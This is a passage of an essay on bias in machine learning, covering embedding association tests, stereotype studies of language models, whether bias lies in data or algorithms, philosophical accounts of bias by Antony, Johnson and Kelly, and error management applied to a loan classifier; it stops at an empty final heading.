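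They modelled their method on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys. People tend to be faster when "flower" shares a key with "pleasant" than when it shares one with "unpleasant", and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of association. Caliskan and colleagues replaced speed with the similarity between two words' lists of numbers (the cosine of the angle between them). To test whether male names are closer to careers and female names to families, they calculated for each name:

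association = average similarity to career words − average similarity to family words

The effect size, d, is the average association of the male names minus that of the female names, divided by the standard deviation across all the names. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.

| Association tested | d in people | d in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
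| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male words with science, female words with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because one measures variation among people and the other measures variation among words. A higher number in the right column does not mean that the embedding was more biased than people are.

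Caliskan and colleagues also compared the embedding with official statistics. Across 50 US occupations in 2015, the strength of an occupation's association with women in the embedding had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in that occupation. For names that both men and women use, the correlation with 1990 census figures was 0.84. So the same procedure recovered a harmless attitude to insects, a demeaning association with African American names and a fairly accurate picture of the labour market. This is good evidence for the third premise, because the calculation did not distinguish between the three.

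In a 2016 Princeton CITP blog post, *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, Narayanan concluded that AI trained on human language will inevitably absorb human biases. The experiments support a weaker claim, that this happens by default, because they used an embedding whose makers had not tried to prevent it. Other researchers were already proposing ways to remove such associations. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) also points out that studies of this kind usually rely on short word lists and often lack neutral words for comparison. The career test used only eight names for each gender. The correlation of 0.90 shows only that the embedding ranked occupations much as the labour market does, and it would be just as high if the embedding had exaggerated every gap by half.

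The associations persist in newer embeddings. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied the same test to embedding models from the Gemma and Qwen3 families. It used invented job postings, some stressing stereotypically male traits such as assertiveness and others stereotypically female traits such as care for others. Effect sizes ranged from 1.01 to 1.45.

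Chatbots get further training after they learn from text, which makes it harder to explain the patterns they take on. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) asked models to pair words with social groups, for example by writing "Ben" or "Julia" next to words about careers and families. A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, and 0 means no overall tendency. They averaged the scores over 15 stereotypes, with and without a reasoning step before the answer.

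| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The Claude row isolates the effect of reasoning better, because Apsel and Jones switched it on and off in a single model. They then tried words such as "cause", a neutral word that often appears near words like "damage" and "chaos". Reasoning did not reduce these associations in the same way, as it should have if it weakened all associations learned from text. A likely explanation is that developers had trained some of the models to treat social stereotypes differently. That would fit the third premise, since the distinction would have come from the developers and not from the text.

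The gender patterns a model shows also depend on its task. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They asked language models the same questions, and the answers of five general-purpose models had an average correlation of 0.81 with the survey. Then they asked eight models, including GPT-5.1, to write material for films, videos and podcasts about someone in one of these roles. The characters' gender shifted towards men by 0.72 on a scale from −2 to 2. For India, Kenya and Nigeria, the shift was clear when the prompts were in Hindi, Swahili or Yoruba, but much smaller and not statistically significant when they were in English.

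Kazemi and colleagues note that the result resembles film and television, where about three quarters of characters are male. They did not examine the models' training data, so it is only plausible that the models learned the pattern there. If they did, a training environment can contain conflicting patterns, and a model may follow one when it answers a question and another when it writes a script.

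### Distorted samples and exaggerated patterns

A learner adjusts to its examples, which may misrepresent the world. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* notes that people write about heads more often than kidneys, though kidneys are no rarer. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) analysed nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women looked younger than men across occupations, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* reports that when the researchers asked ChatGPT to write résumés, it made candidates with female names 1.6 years younger on average than those with male names, and then ranked the women as less qualified.

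This age gap misrepresents the workforce, so nobody can defend it as regrettable but accurate. The argument from adjustment still explains how a model could acquire the gap, but only if the "training environment" includes the habits of the people who choose and publish pictures. If a program is meant to predict facts about workers, the gap is an error by that standard.

Training can also exaggerate a pattern that the examples represent correctly. Suppose 80% of the engineers in some records are men, and a program must predict each engineer's gender with no other information. If it always predicts "man", it is wrong 20% of the time. If it predicts "man" at random 80% of the time, it matches the true proportions but is wrong 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). The more accurate program therefore labels 100% of the engineers as men, when only 80% are. The loan threshold similarly turned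 the two districts' default rates of 22% and 38% into flagging rates of 0% and 100%.

*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) cites two 2018 studies in which recommendation programs gave results more biased than their training data. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues had four language models write more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. The workers in these profiles were far less mixed than those in real occupations. In the median occupation, the more common gender made up 100% of workers with DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, 99% with GPT-4 and 89% with Gemini 2.5. Gemini also made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic.

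Van der Linden and colleagues compared the profiles with labour statistics, not the models' training texts, so some of the exaggeration may already have been in the texts. Also, in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the more common gender in the profiles was the opposite of the real one, which would not happen if a model only reproduced or exaggerated the makeup of the workforce. Women are 23% of US chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini also made 78% of engineers women, compared with 15% in reality. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that safety training had overcorrected.

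### Is the bias in the data or the algorithm?

In June 2020, Twitter users shared an image showing that a program for sharpening photographs had turned a blurry but recognisable Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". The program's training photographs showed mostly white people, and LeCun said that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. LeCun then had a public dispute with Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. Stinson uses the episode to ask whether an algorithm itself can be biased.

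Whether an algorithm can itself be biased depends on what "algorithm" means. Nobody thinks that arithmetic alone discriminates, and nearly everyone agrees that a whole hiring system can. Stinson uses the word for something in between, a set of rules for a particular task. By this definition, even alphabetical order can be biased. In the 2020–21 school year, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically. They hadn't hired enough teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. The pupils whose names began with Z were overwhelmingly Chinese-Canadian. Stinson also calculates from the 2000 US census that 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. There was no faulty dataset to correct. The same rule did no harm when it was used to assign students to exam halls.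 Stinson once supervised a hall where nearly all the students were Asian because their names began with Z, but they had the same desks and lighting as everyone else.

The Toronto boards used no learned classifier, so the case shows only that a rule can disadvantage a group without any bad training data. Stinson's other main example is closer to machine learning. The UK cancelled its 2020 A-level exams, which decide university places, because of COVID-19. A model used each school's past results to adjust the grades teachers had given. If no pupil at a school had ever received the top grade, A*, the model could not predict an A* for any current pupil. Pupils at fee-paying schools gained on average, and pupils at state schools in poor areas lost. Some had their grades lowered from A* to C and lost their university places.

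Stinson argues that the fault was in tying each pupil's grade so closely to the school's history, and that the training data were not the problem. The data covered every school, and exam results are probably less biased than teachers' grades. It was also reasonable to adjust for schools that mark generously. LeCun's side could answer that the schools' histories recorded unequal schooling, so the inequality was in the data. Both accounts are true, because the model would have done less harm if the schools had been more equal or if it had given more weight to the pupil's own work.

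Some effects of design appear even when the data are complete and correct. Stinson gives the example of k-means, a standard program that sorts cases into a chosen number of clusters by minimising the total squared distance between each case and the centre of its cluster. Suppose a bank uses it to design two repayment plans. Of its borrowers, 500 can afford £100 a month, 500 can afford £200, and 10 members of a small minority can afford £400. The program sets the plans at £100 and about £204, for a total squared distance of about 392,000. Giving the minority its own plan would mean a single £150 plan for everyone else, and a total of 2,500,000. The minority therefore gets a plan that is about £196 a month less than its members can afford. Stinson describes work by Ghadiri and colleagues that changed the quantity being minimised so that a smaller group in this position gets its own cluster.

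LeCun's Senegal example shows that changing the data can change which people a system works badly for. It does not show that the data are the only cause, because changing the objective can have the same effect. Stinson also distinguishes where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. Engineers may still be responsible for a bias found in the data, because they may have chosen those data carelessly.

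### From where a bias came from to whether it is a defect

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* describes two ways to dismiss worries about learned bias. One can say that the program has merely learned what reality looks like, or that such biases are unavoidable. Someone who gives either response is inferring from how a bias arose that nothing is wrong with it.

A bias that results from normal learning can still be a defect. If a prejudiced person labels the training records, a learner that works perfectly will reproduce the prejudice, and its predictions will be wrong. Similarly, normal human vision can make people see bumps on a flat page.

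A defender could limit the premise to learners trained on accurate records. The classifier's scores might then be right about how often each kind of applicant defaults, but accuracy is only one standard for a decision. In 1988, as Johnson recounts, the Commission for Racial Equality found that a program for screening applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names. Its makers had carefully studied how staff screened applicants. Matching the staff's choices did not make the program fair, because those choices were themselves unfair.

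A pattern's unjust origin also does not show that it is a defect. Suppose a city is looking for homes with lead pipes and finds that postcodes predict them, because officials once neglected the districts where group B lived. Despite the pattern's unjust cause, a program that uses it will direct repairs to the people whom the neglect harmed.

The argument from adjustment applies only to a learner that pursues accuracy and nothing else, so such biases cannot be excused as unavoidable. The bank in the postcode example could drop the postcode and accept an average loss of 0.2100 instead of 0.2036. A real bank would have other features to use, though some of those would be proxies too. Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution, because someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up and for whose benefit.

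## Two accounts of bias: a function of inference or a departure from a norm

A definition of bias might settle whether a bias is a defect if its origin does not. Philosophers have developed two general accounts. Louise Antony and Gabbrielle Johnson define bias by its role in reasoning, which is to let a person or program reach a conclusion when the evidence is compatible with several. A bias in this sense can be harmless or even indispensable. Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm, and on his account the word usually expresses a criticism.

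### Bias as a way to settle what the evidence leaves open

In *The Importance of Being Partial*, Antony (2022) starts from a dictionary sense of "bias" as a bent or tendency. A slightly bent coin, for example, lands more often with the concave side up. A magician can use such a coin without doing anything wrong, but it is wrong to bet with it against people who think it is fair. Antony thinks human biases are also good or bad depending on where they operate.

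Antony contrasts this view with a popular ideal of objectivity, in which people base their opinions strictly on the evidence and keep their emotions out of it. Someone who achieved this would know less than other people, because the evidence always fits more than one hypothesis. Antony follows the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who thought that people choose among these hypotheses using assumptions they bring to every problem, such as a preference for simplicity. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly argued that children must be born with limits on which grammars they consider, because they master their language by about the age of four even though the speech they hear is compatible with many grammars.

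Johnson applies this idea to prejudice with the story of Mary, whom several evaluators reject for graduate school in mathematics. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at logical thinking. Ms. O believes in equality but feels that Mary is unsuitable, for reasons she never states and couldn't defend. MatGPT is a program that learned from records of which past students had successful careers, and most of the successful students were men. Mr. T relies on a sexist belief, Ms. O on an unconscious association, and MatGPT on a formula for similarity. But all three go from the information that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable, so on Johnson's account they share the same bias.

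This explains why a bias can survive attempts to remove it. Johnson considers the assumption that men are dangerous. In a person's thinking, it might rest on a belief that men share a violent nature, which argument could change. In the same person's vision, it might rest on a statistical link picked up from the media, which makes an ambiguous object look more like a weapon when a man is holding it. Johnson suggests that seeing many counterexamples would correct the visual bias better than argument would. Similarly, persuading Mr. T that he is wrong would not change MatGPT.

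Dr. R's case is harder to fit into the account because the inputs include only Mary's test scores, not the fact that she is a woman. If the method is still biased against women, as Johnson argues, the bias lies partly in the relation between the method and the society around it. Of the two cities with identical records, the classifier would presumably have this kind of bias only in the one where employers refuse to promote members of group B, and nobody could discover the difference by inspecting the program. Johnson also calls the background to Dr. R's case "discriminatory", which is a judgement as well as a description, so this part of the account is less neutral than the rest.

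The account applies to a learned classifier at two stages. During training, several rules fit the records, and the learner's inductive bias selects one, such as R4, which flags everyone who has missed a payment. When the bank uses R4, the rule itself acts as an assumption that settles what an applicant's features do not determine. The social patterns that a learner picks up from its training environment are biases at this second stage, while Mitchell's argument concerns only the first.

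Holroyd (2014) objected that an earlier version of Antony's view counts too much as bias. Researchers who study implicit bias want to isolate the harmful associations, and a definition that also covers the useful ones doesn't do that. Holroyd suggested reserving the word "bias" for associations that distort judgement by making it depart from the norms of rationality. Johnson accepts that the functional account needs an additional theory of what makes some biases bad.

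### Bias as departure from a norm

"Bias" entered English in the 1500s, and one of its earliest uses was in lawn bowls. According to an excerpt from Kelly's book in Princeton Alumni Weekly, makers weighted one side of each ball with lead so that it would curve. Most modern uses keep the idea of something being pulled off the path it would otherwise take.

In *Bias*, Kelly (2022) argues that objectionable biases are systematic departures from genuine norms or standards of correctness. "Systematic" excludes random mistakes. A court that occasionally convicts an innocent person because of faulty evidence need not be biased, but a judge who wrongly convicts people because he believes members of one race are probably guilty is biased. "Genuine" excludes norms that are merely conventional or statistical. The norms can be moral, such as respect for other people, or epistemic, such as fitting one's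 beliefs to the evidence. An evaluator who ignores a candidate's exceptional grades in mathematics because she is a woman violates both kinds of norm.

The norm that applies can depend on a person's role. Kelly imagines Frieda, who is convinced before a trial that the defendant is guilty. She is biased if she is the judge, but not if she is a witness who saw the crime.

The account also explains why people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about bias. Two people might accept every number in the loan table, including the false positive rates of 10% and 26.7%. If one thinks the bank owes both groups the same protection from wrongful flags, and the other thinks it owes them only accurate estimates, they will disagree about whether the classifier is biased. More data on the same classifier would not settle this, because they disagree about which norm is genuine.

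A bias in this sense can still be the right choice overall. A 2023 Public Discourse review of Kelly's book describes a basketball referee whose family will be murdered by terrorists unless he obeys their order to fix a game. His calls are biased if he obeys, but he is morally obliged to make them. The review also describes a pollster who interviews people in only one small Californian city, which happens to match the whole country perfectly, so the biased method produces an unbiased result. A classifier could likewise pass a check of its outputs but fail a check of how its makers collected the data.

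### Three test cases

A bent coin that lands heads 60% of the time departs systematically from the 50% of a fair coin, but nobody criticizes the coin for this. Kelly therefore distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias", which expresses criticism, from a non-pejorative one. The coin is biased in the non-pejorative sense because it breaks the symmetry of equal chances for heads and tails.

Johnson gives a harder case, someone who consistently pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". This is a systematic departure from a norm, but few people would call it a bias. Kelly acknowledges such cases, and adds the person who always makes the same mistake in long division. He replies that he is offering an explication, Rudolf Carnap's term for a precise replacement for a vague everyday concept, which may depart from ordinary usage at the margins. He also observes that typical biases violate the principle of treating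 like cases alike. Someone who mispronounces Gödel's name the same way every time does not violate that principle.

The book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the exceptions are too numerous to be marginal. For example, it argues that people who keep committing the same logical fallacy are bad at logic, not biased. It also describes a basketball referee who penalises the attacker in every collision, even when the defender illegally moved into the attacker's path. Because he does this equally often to both teams, the review calls him incompetent but unbiased. That verdict is debatable, since his mistakes always favour defenders over attackers, and a player who mostly attacks could reasonably call him biased.

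The example makes the appeal to symmetry look less decisive. Almost any systematic mistake is asymmetrical under some comparison, so someone still has to decide which comparison matters. The mispronouncer treats Gödel's name differently from the names he gets right. The kitchen scale's errors don't depend on who is cooking, but they lean in one direction.

The remaining test case is Buridan's ass, a donkey standing exactly halfway between two identical bales of hay. If it always treated like cases alike, it would starve. Kelly concludes that people, like donkeys, must sometimes treat like cases differently, so treating them alike is not always a genuine norm. A donkey that always went left would be biased only in the sense that a coin can be. Johnson thinks the two accounts converge here, because a bias settles which bale the donkey chooses, just as it settles which rule to choose when the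 records leave that open.

The two accounts agree only about cases where the evidence is tied. In *In Defense of Bias* (2025), his reply to critics in a symposium on the book, Kelly argues that many standard examples of bias are not best understood as involving underdetermination. Johnson had already discussed a similar worry about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone with this bias may ignore evidence that clearly supports one side, so the bias isn't breaking a tie. Johnson suggests that such biases may have evolved from capacities that did solve problems of underdetermination, but admits that those problems are hard to identify. This makes the functional account less convincing for bias in people than for bias in learned classifiers, which always have to go beyond their examples.

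Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, criticizes Kelly's distinction between pejorative and non-pejorative senses of "bias". Kelly uses the distinction to defend his account against counterexamples and to respond to sceptics who say that people cannot know the external world is real, conceding that people are biased against the sceptics' hypotheses. Berker argues that the distinction fails in both places, and doubts that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense at all. Kelly replies that not every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse.

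The history of the word supports Kelly's reply. The lead in a bowl was there on purpose, and the game depended on it. But a word's neutral technical meaning need not name the same thing as the everyday criticism, as the "bias" constants in neural networks show. If Berker is right about ordinary English, Mitchell could go on using "inductive bias" as a technical term, but it would not follow from learning's need for bias that bias in the ordinary sense can't be all bad.

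### Error, inequality and process

Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, use Kelly's remarks on symmetry to define bias in AI as a violation of a symmetry standard that is relevant in the context. They reject the simpler definition of bias as any deviation from a standard, because it would count every crime as a bias, as well as an athlete's failure to qualify for a team. They sort most AI biases into three classes.

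| Class | What fails to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error bias | The system's picture and the thing it represents | A default rate of 25% for a group whose true rate is 20% |
| Inequality bias | The treatment of different groups or cases | False positive rates of 10% and 26.7% |
| Process bias | The system's procedure and an ideal procedure | Conclusions that violate the rules of probability |

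One system can have several of these at once. Waters and Honenberger imagine a food charity whose policy is to rank requests by need and then by distance. In practice it puts every request from certain places at the bottom, which departs from its own procedure and also treats people unequally.

Removing one asymmetry can also create another. If the bank gives everyone in group A a score of 0.2 and everyone in group B a score of 0.4, the scores match the two default rates but differ between the groups. If it gives everyone 0.3, the scores are equal but 0.1 too high for group A and 0.1 too low for group B. No classifier can have both equal scores and accurate averages here, so none can avoid every asymmetry.

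Waters and Honenberger regard error biases in a system's outputs as mostly bad and some inductive bias as necessary. They think unequal treatment may be good or bad.

They also limit what follows from Mitchell's argument. A choice between rules that looks arbitrary given only the records may be well supported by the bank's other knowledge. If the bank has good evidence that a second loan makes no difference to defaults, its preference for R4 over R1 reflects a relevant difference between the rules. Some biases are also worse than none. If R4 is true, a learner that returns R5 is wrong about every kind of applicant missing from its records, and the bank might do better with a program that declined to make predictions about them.

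The definition's weakness is that "symmetry" covers very different relations. For an inequality bias the relation is between people, while for an error bias it is between a number and a fact, and any mistake breaks it. A scale with randomly scattered readings would therefore count as biased, because the definition does not require errors to be systematic, even though Waters and Honenberger describe error biases that way. Their classes are more useful as questions to ask about a system than as evidence that all biases are the same kind of thing.

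### Are mental shortcuts errors?

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about the mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that Tversky and Kahneman blamed for systematic errors. One is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has just read about a plane crash may overestimate the danger of flying. Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such shortcuts, which he called "fast and frugal", often work as well as more careful methods in the complicated environments where people use them.

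Waters and Honenberger explain that a shortcut can be more accurate than a careful method when data are scarce (as in the bank's estimate from 10 records) or noisy, or when new cases differ from old ones.

Johnson compares the functional account to Gigerenzer's view and the norm-theoretic account to Kahneman and Tversky's. The comparison is helpful but a little too simple, because Gigerenzer also applies a norm when he judges a shortcut by how well it works in its environment. Kahneman and Tversky compared people's answers with the rules of logic and probability. A shortcut can break those rules and still give good answers most of the time, so the dispute is partly about which standard to use. It is also partly factual, since researchers can measure how often a shortcut succeeds outside the laboratory. The wheel of fortune experiment, for example, doesn't show how often anchoring misleads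 people in ordinary life, where a number someone has just mentioned is more likely to be relevant.

### The bias paradox

If all inquiry depends on bias, it is unclear on what grounds anyone can criticise a particular bias. Antony calls this the bias paradox and traces it to a problem in feminist philosophy. In the 1980s, as more women entered universities, feminist scholars showed that men's dominance had distorted research in fields such as history, economics and biology. Some philosophers went further and rejected the ideal of impartiality, arguing that every inquirer sees the world from a limited position. But if nobody can be impartial, men's partiality no longer looks like a fault. A bank could similarly defend its classifier by saying that every learner has a bias.

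Antony's solution follows Quine in assuming that people gain knowledge and asking how they do so. Some biases help people get things right, while others mislead them. Anyone can criticise the misleading ones for producing falsehoods without claiming to be free of bias. For example, the visual assumption that light comes from above helps people see correctly on land but would mislead them on the seabed.

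The same mental habit can therefore be good in one environment and bad in another. Antony describes research by the psychologist Susan Gelman and others on people's tendency to think that members of a category share a hidden nature. Children who heard that Rosie "is a carrot-eater" were much more likely to expect others in the same setting to eat carrots than children who heard that she eats carrots whenever she can. Adults accept that ticks carry Lyme disease, although only a tiny fraction of ticks do. Such generalisations are often useful, but when people apply the habit to an unfamiliar religious or ethnic group, they can come to see the violence of a few members as part of the whole group's nature.

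This solution is somewhat circular, because people have to use other biases to find out whether a bias has succeeded. Antony replies, echoing Hume, that people have no choice, since they couldn't learn anything without such assumptions. Antony does not extend this tolerance to wishful thinking, which the facts do not correct. Antony also keeps objectivity as an ideal for people's interests, so tobacco companies, for example, should not fund research into the effects of smoking.

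The test of success does not rule out a generalisation that is true because of an injustice. Antony grants that most women probably do value family over career, but argues that this is true only because injustice has deformed the reality it describes. On this view, asserting the generalisation can do harm even though it is true. When it is used to explain why elite universities have so few women scientists, it suggests that women's preferences are naturally different and draws attention away from the conditions that force women, but not men, to choose between family and career.

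That criticism is about explanation, and the loan classifier doesn't explain anything. It might give members of group B higher scores because employers underpay them, and the scores might be accurate. Antony says that in a society shaped by injustice, people won't learn what they want to know from the patterns they notice. This applies to the bank if it wants to know who would repay if employers paid everyone fairly, but not if it wants to know who will default at current wages, which accurate scores predict. So the complaint has to be that the bank is asking the wrong question or that it shouldn't use the answer as it does, and either complaint needs a norm other than predictive success.

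Johnson mentions the philosopher Jessie Munton, who tries to avoid this step by arguing that a social bias in perception deserves less epistemic credit, even if it matches a real regularity, when that regularity could easily have been different. This is a reasonable warning against treating current default rates as a permanent fact about group B, but a weak objection to a bank that predicts next year's defaults and retrains its classifier when wages change.

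Antony also concludes from these cases that the problem is the environment, not the bias. Similarly, Antony sees nothing wrong with parents favouring their own children in a just society, but thinks it is unjustifiable where other children lack good schools and health care. The remedy is to give every child those things, not to stop parents from caring more about their own. In lending, this would mean ending the underpayment of group B, which would improve the classifier's effects without changing how it learns. But the bank would still have to decide what to do about this year's applicants.

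### How far the dispute is verbal

The two accounts give different descriptions of the same cases. The table applies them to four versions of the loan classifier.

| Case | Functional account | Norm-theoretic account |
|---|---|---|
| The learner prefers rules with one feature | A bias, and a necessary kind | No objectionable bias unless the preference violates a genuine norm |
| The program adds 0.1 to every applicant's score | Not clearly a bias, since the addition settles nothing that was open | A bias, because it departs systematically from accuracy |
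| The classifier reproduces a clerk's prejudiced labels | A bias; a separate norm explains why it is bad | A bias, because it departs from accuracy and perhaps from fairness |
| The scores are accurate, but employers underpay group B | A bias; whether it is bad is a further question | An objectionable bias only if some genuine norm requires more than accuracy |

On the functional account, a classifier's bias can be a normal product of learning, which leaves open whether it is a defect. On Kelly's account, an objectionable bias is by definition a defect, at least relative to the norm it violates, but it may also be a normal product of learning, as with the prejudiced labels. So neither account supports the argument that a bias cannot be a defect if learning naturally produces it.

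Much of the disagreement disappears without the word "bias". Antony and Kelly could agree that learners need assumptions, that some of these assumptions lead to falsehoods, and that some true generalisations result from injustice. Kelly's definition covers only objectionable biases, while Johnson's functional account also covers useful ones, so someone could use Johnson's account to find biases and Kelly's to judge them. Johnson recommends something close to this.

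The two sides would still disagree about whether biases such as confirmation bias come from a capacity for dealing with incomplete evidence, which is a question for psychology. If these biases do not, a remedy designed for mistaken generalisations may not work on them. The two sides would also disagree about which norms are genuine. In the last row of the table, they can agree on every score, wage and default, and still have to decide whether the bank owes group B anything more than accuracy.

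## When a classifier is in error and when it is doing what it was trained to do

People who disagree about what the bank owes group B disagree about standards, and a single decision can meet one standard and fail another. In the earlier example, 100 applicants have the same income and credit history, and 30 of them default. They all score 0.3, which is above the bank's threshold of 0.2, so the bank refuses them all. The bank is wrong about each of the 70 who would have repaid, but better training could not prevent those mistakes.

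### Four standards for one decision

The simplest standard is the recorded label. A decision fails it if the classifier flags someone whose label turns out to be 0, or doesn't flag someone whose label turns out to be 1.

The training objective is the total that training is meant to minimise, such as squared error or the loss from all mistakes. It applies directly to rules and only indirectly to single decisions. A decision meets it if the rule with the lowest expected total would make the same decision. The 70 refusals meet the training objective even though they are wrong according to the labels.

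The people who deploy a classifier also have a purpose. A bank, for example, may want to lend to those who will repay. The people the classifier judges may be owed accurate records, a chance to explain themselves or equal treatment, whatever the bank wants.

| Case | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| A software fault leaves an applicant with a score of 0.9 unflagged, and she happens to repay | Recorded label | Training objective |
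| The labels record late payments, which the classifier predicts as well as possible, but many late payers have irregular wages and repay in full | Training objective | Purpose |
| The bank could identify many reliable applicants with a short interview, but refuses them because interviews cost more than the lost loans | Purpose | Claims of those judged |

A decision can also fail an early standard but meet a later one. For example, if a prejudiced clerk wrote the labels, a classifier that disagrees with the clerk may serve both the bank and its applicants better than one that agrees.

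### Why the best classifier is "biased"

Signal detection theory, which studies how people and instruments distinguish signals from noise, shows how far the first two standards can diverge. Suppose the bank has a cruder classifier than before, which reduces everything it knows about an applicant to one number, x. The values of x follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred on 0 for repayers and on 1 for defaulters. These curves are the same in groups A and B. Because the curves for repayers and defaulters overlap, every cut-off produces mistakes.

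The likelihood ratio measures how much more common a given x is among defaulters than among repayers. For these two curves it is

L(x) = e^(x − 1/2)

so x = 1/2 is equally common in both. To get the odds that an applicant will default, the bank multiplies L(x) by p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate. If the two kinds of mistake cost the same, it should flag anyone whose odds exceed 1:

L(x) > (1 − p)/p, or equivalently x > 1/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)

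| | Group A (p = 20%) | Group B (p = 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut-off | 1.89 | 0.91 |
| Repayers wrongly flagged | 3% | 18% |
| Defaulters missed | 81% | 46% |
| Mistakes per 1,000 applicants | 186 | 295 |
| Mistakes per 1,000 with a cut-off of 0.5 | 309 | 309 |

A repayer in group B is about six times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group A, although x is equally informative about both groups. The classifier has not malfunctioned, since no other rule that uses x and the group label makes fewer mistakes. A cut-off of 0.5 for everyone would give the groups equal error rates but would add more than 120 mistakes per 1,000 applicants in group A. Of every 1,000 applicants in group A, the most accurate classifier flags about 61, while 200 default, so the share flagged has a large statistical bias as an estimate of the default rate.

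Unequal costs move the cut-off again. The rule becomes

L(x) > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a wrongful flag ÷ cost of a missed defaulter)

With costs of 1 and 4, both cut-offs fall by ln 4, or about 1.39, to 0.5 in group A and −0.48 in group B. The bank now wrongly flags 31% of group A's repayers and 68% of group B's. Among all 2,000 applicants, the number of mistakes rises from 481 to 747, but their total cost falls from about 1,520 units to 1,015. Given its costs and information, the bank cannot improve this classifier, which would refuse loans to most of group B's reliable applicants.

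### Biased decisions and biased beliefs

Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, apply the same reasoning to evolution. According to error management theory, if one kind of error has regularly done more harm than another, natural selection should favour minds that lean towards the less harmful one. One piece of evidence comes from John Neuhoff's experiments, in which people judged sounds of rising loudness to be approaching faster than matched sounds of falling loudness were moving away. An approaching object may hurt someone who gets ready too late, whereas getting ready too early is usually harmless. Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, conclude that a bias doesn't by itself prove a flaw in the mind's design.

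In Haselton and Nettle's main example, an animal sees something that could be a snake or a stick. Sticks are nine times as common, a needless retreat has a loss of 1 unit, and failing to notice a snake has a loss of up to 50. When that loss is 50, the animal should retreat whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 9 × 1/50, or 0.18, so it should retreat even when a stick is over five times as likely as a snake to look like what it sees. Because sticks are also nine times as common, the object at that threshold is 50 times as likely to be a stick as a snake. Haselton and Nettle put this figure at just over five because they leave out the base rate. The correction strengthens their point, since the animal should retreat even from a 2% chance of a snake.

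Haselton and Nettle call a decision unbiased if its cut-off is a likelihood ratio of 1, and biased otherwise. By this definition, an animal that allows for the rarity of snakes is biased, and so is the bank when it uses a cut-off of 1.89 in group A. Once the bank counts a missed defaulter as four times worse, the cost ratio happens to cancel group A's base rate exactly, and the classifier becomes "unbiased". McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that a likelihood ratio of 1 is a neutral cut-off only when both possibilities are equally common. Haselton and Nettle mention this condition, but it rarely holds.

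McKay and Efferson's main objection to error management theory is that it fails to distinguish biased beliefs from biased decisions. They imagine the actor George Clooney in a bar, knowing that 2% of women would welcome an approach from him. If missing an opportunity is far worse for him than being slapped, a 1% chance of success may be enough to justify an approach. He then approaches every woman he meets and gets slapped 98% of the time. His behaviour is extremely lopsided even though all his beliefs are accurate. Ordinary decision theory already predicts this behaviour, so it can't be what is new in error management theory.

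The claim that evolution distorts beliefs themselves would be new, but McKay and Efferson think it needs a further assumption. Someone who knew exactly when an object would arrive could move early without misjudging its speed. A distorted estimate is useful only if something prevents an accurate one, for example if the brain tissue needed for accuracy would use too much energy. Dominic Johnson and colleagues (2013) include such constraints in their later statement of the theory. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, call for more study of constraints. They also distinguish cognitive biases, which can be optimal, from what they call outcome biases, which are not.

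In a classifier, the score plays the part of the belief and the flag plays the part of the decision. Suppose the bank builds its costs into training by counting squared errors on defaulters four times. The score that minimises this loss for an applicant whose probability of default is p is no longer p but

4p / (1 + 3p)

An applicant with a 20% chance of default gets a score of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank flags exactly the people it would have flagged with accurate scores and a threshold of 0.2. But a loan officer who sees the 0.5 would think the applicant is as likely to default as to repay. An evolved brain might have no more efficient way to be cautious, but the bank can keep its scores accurate and lower the threshold, so error management doesn't justify distorting the scores.

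### A program that predicted costs well and needs badly

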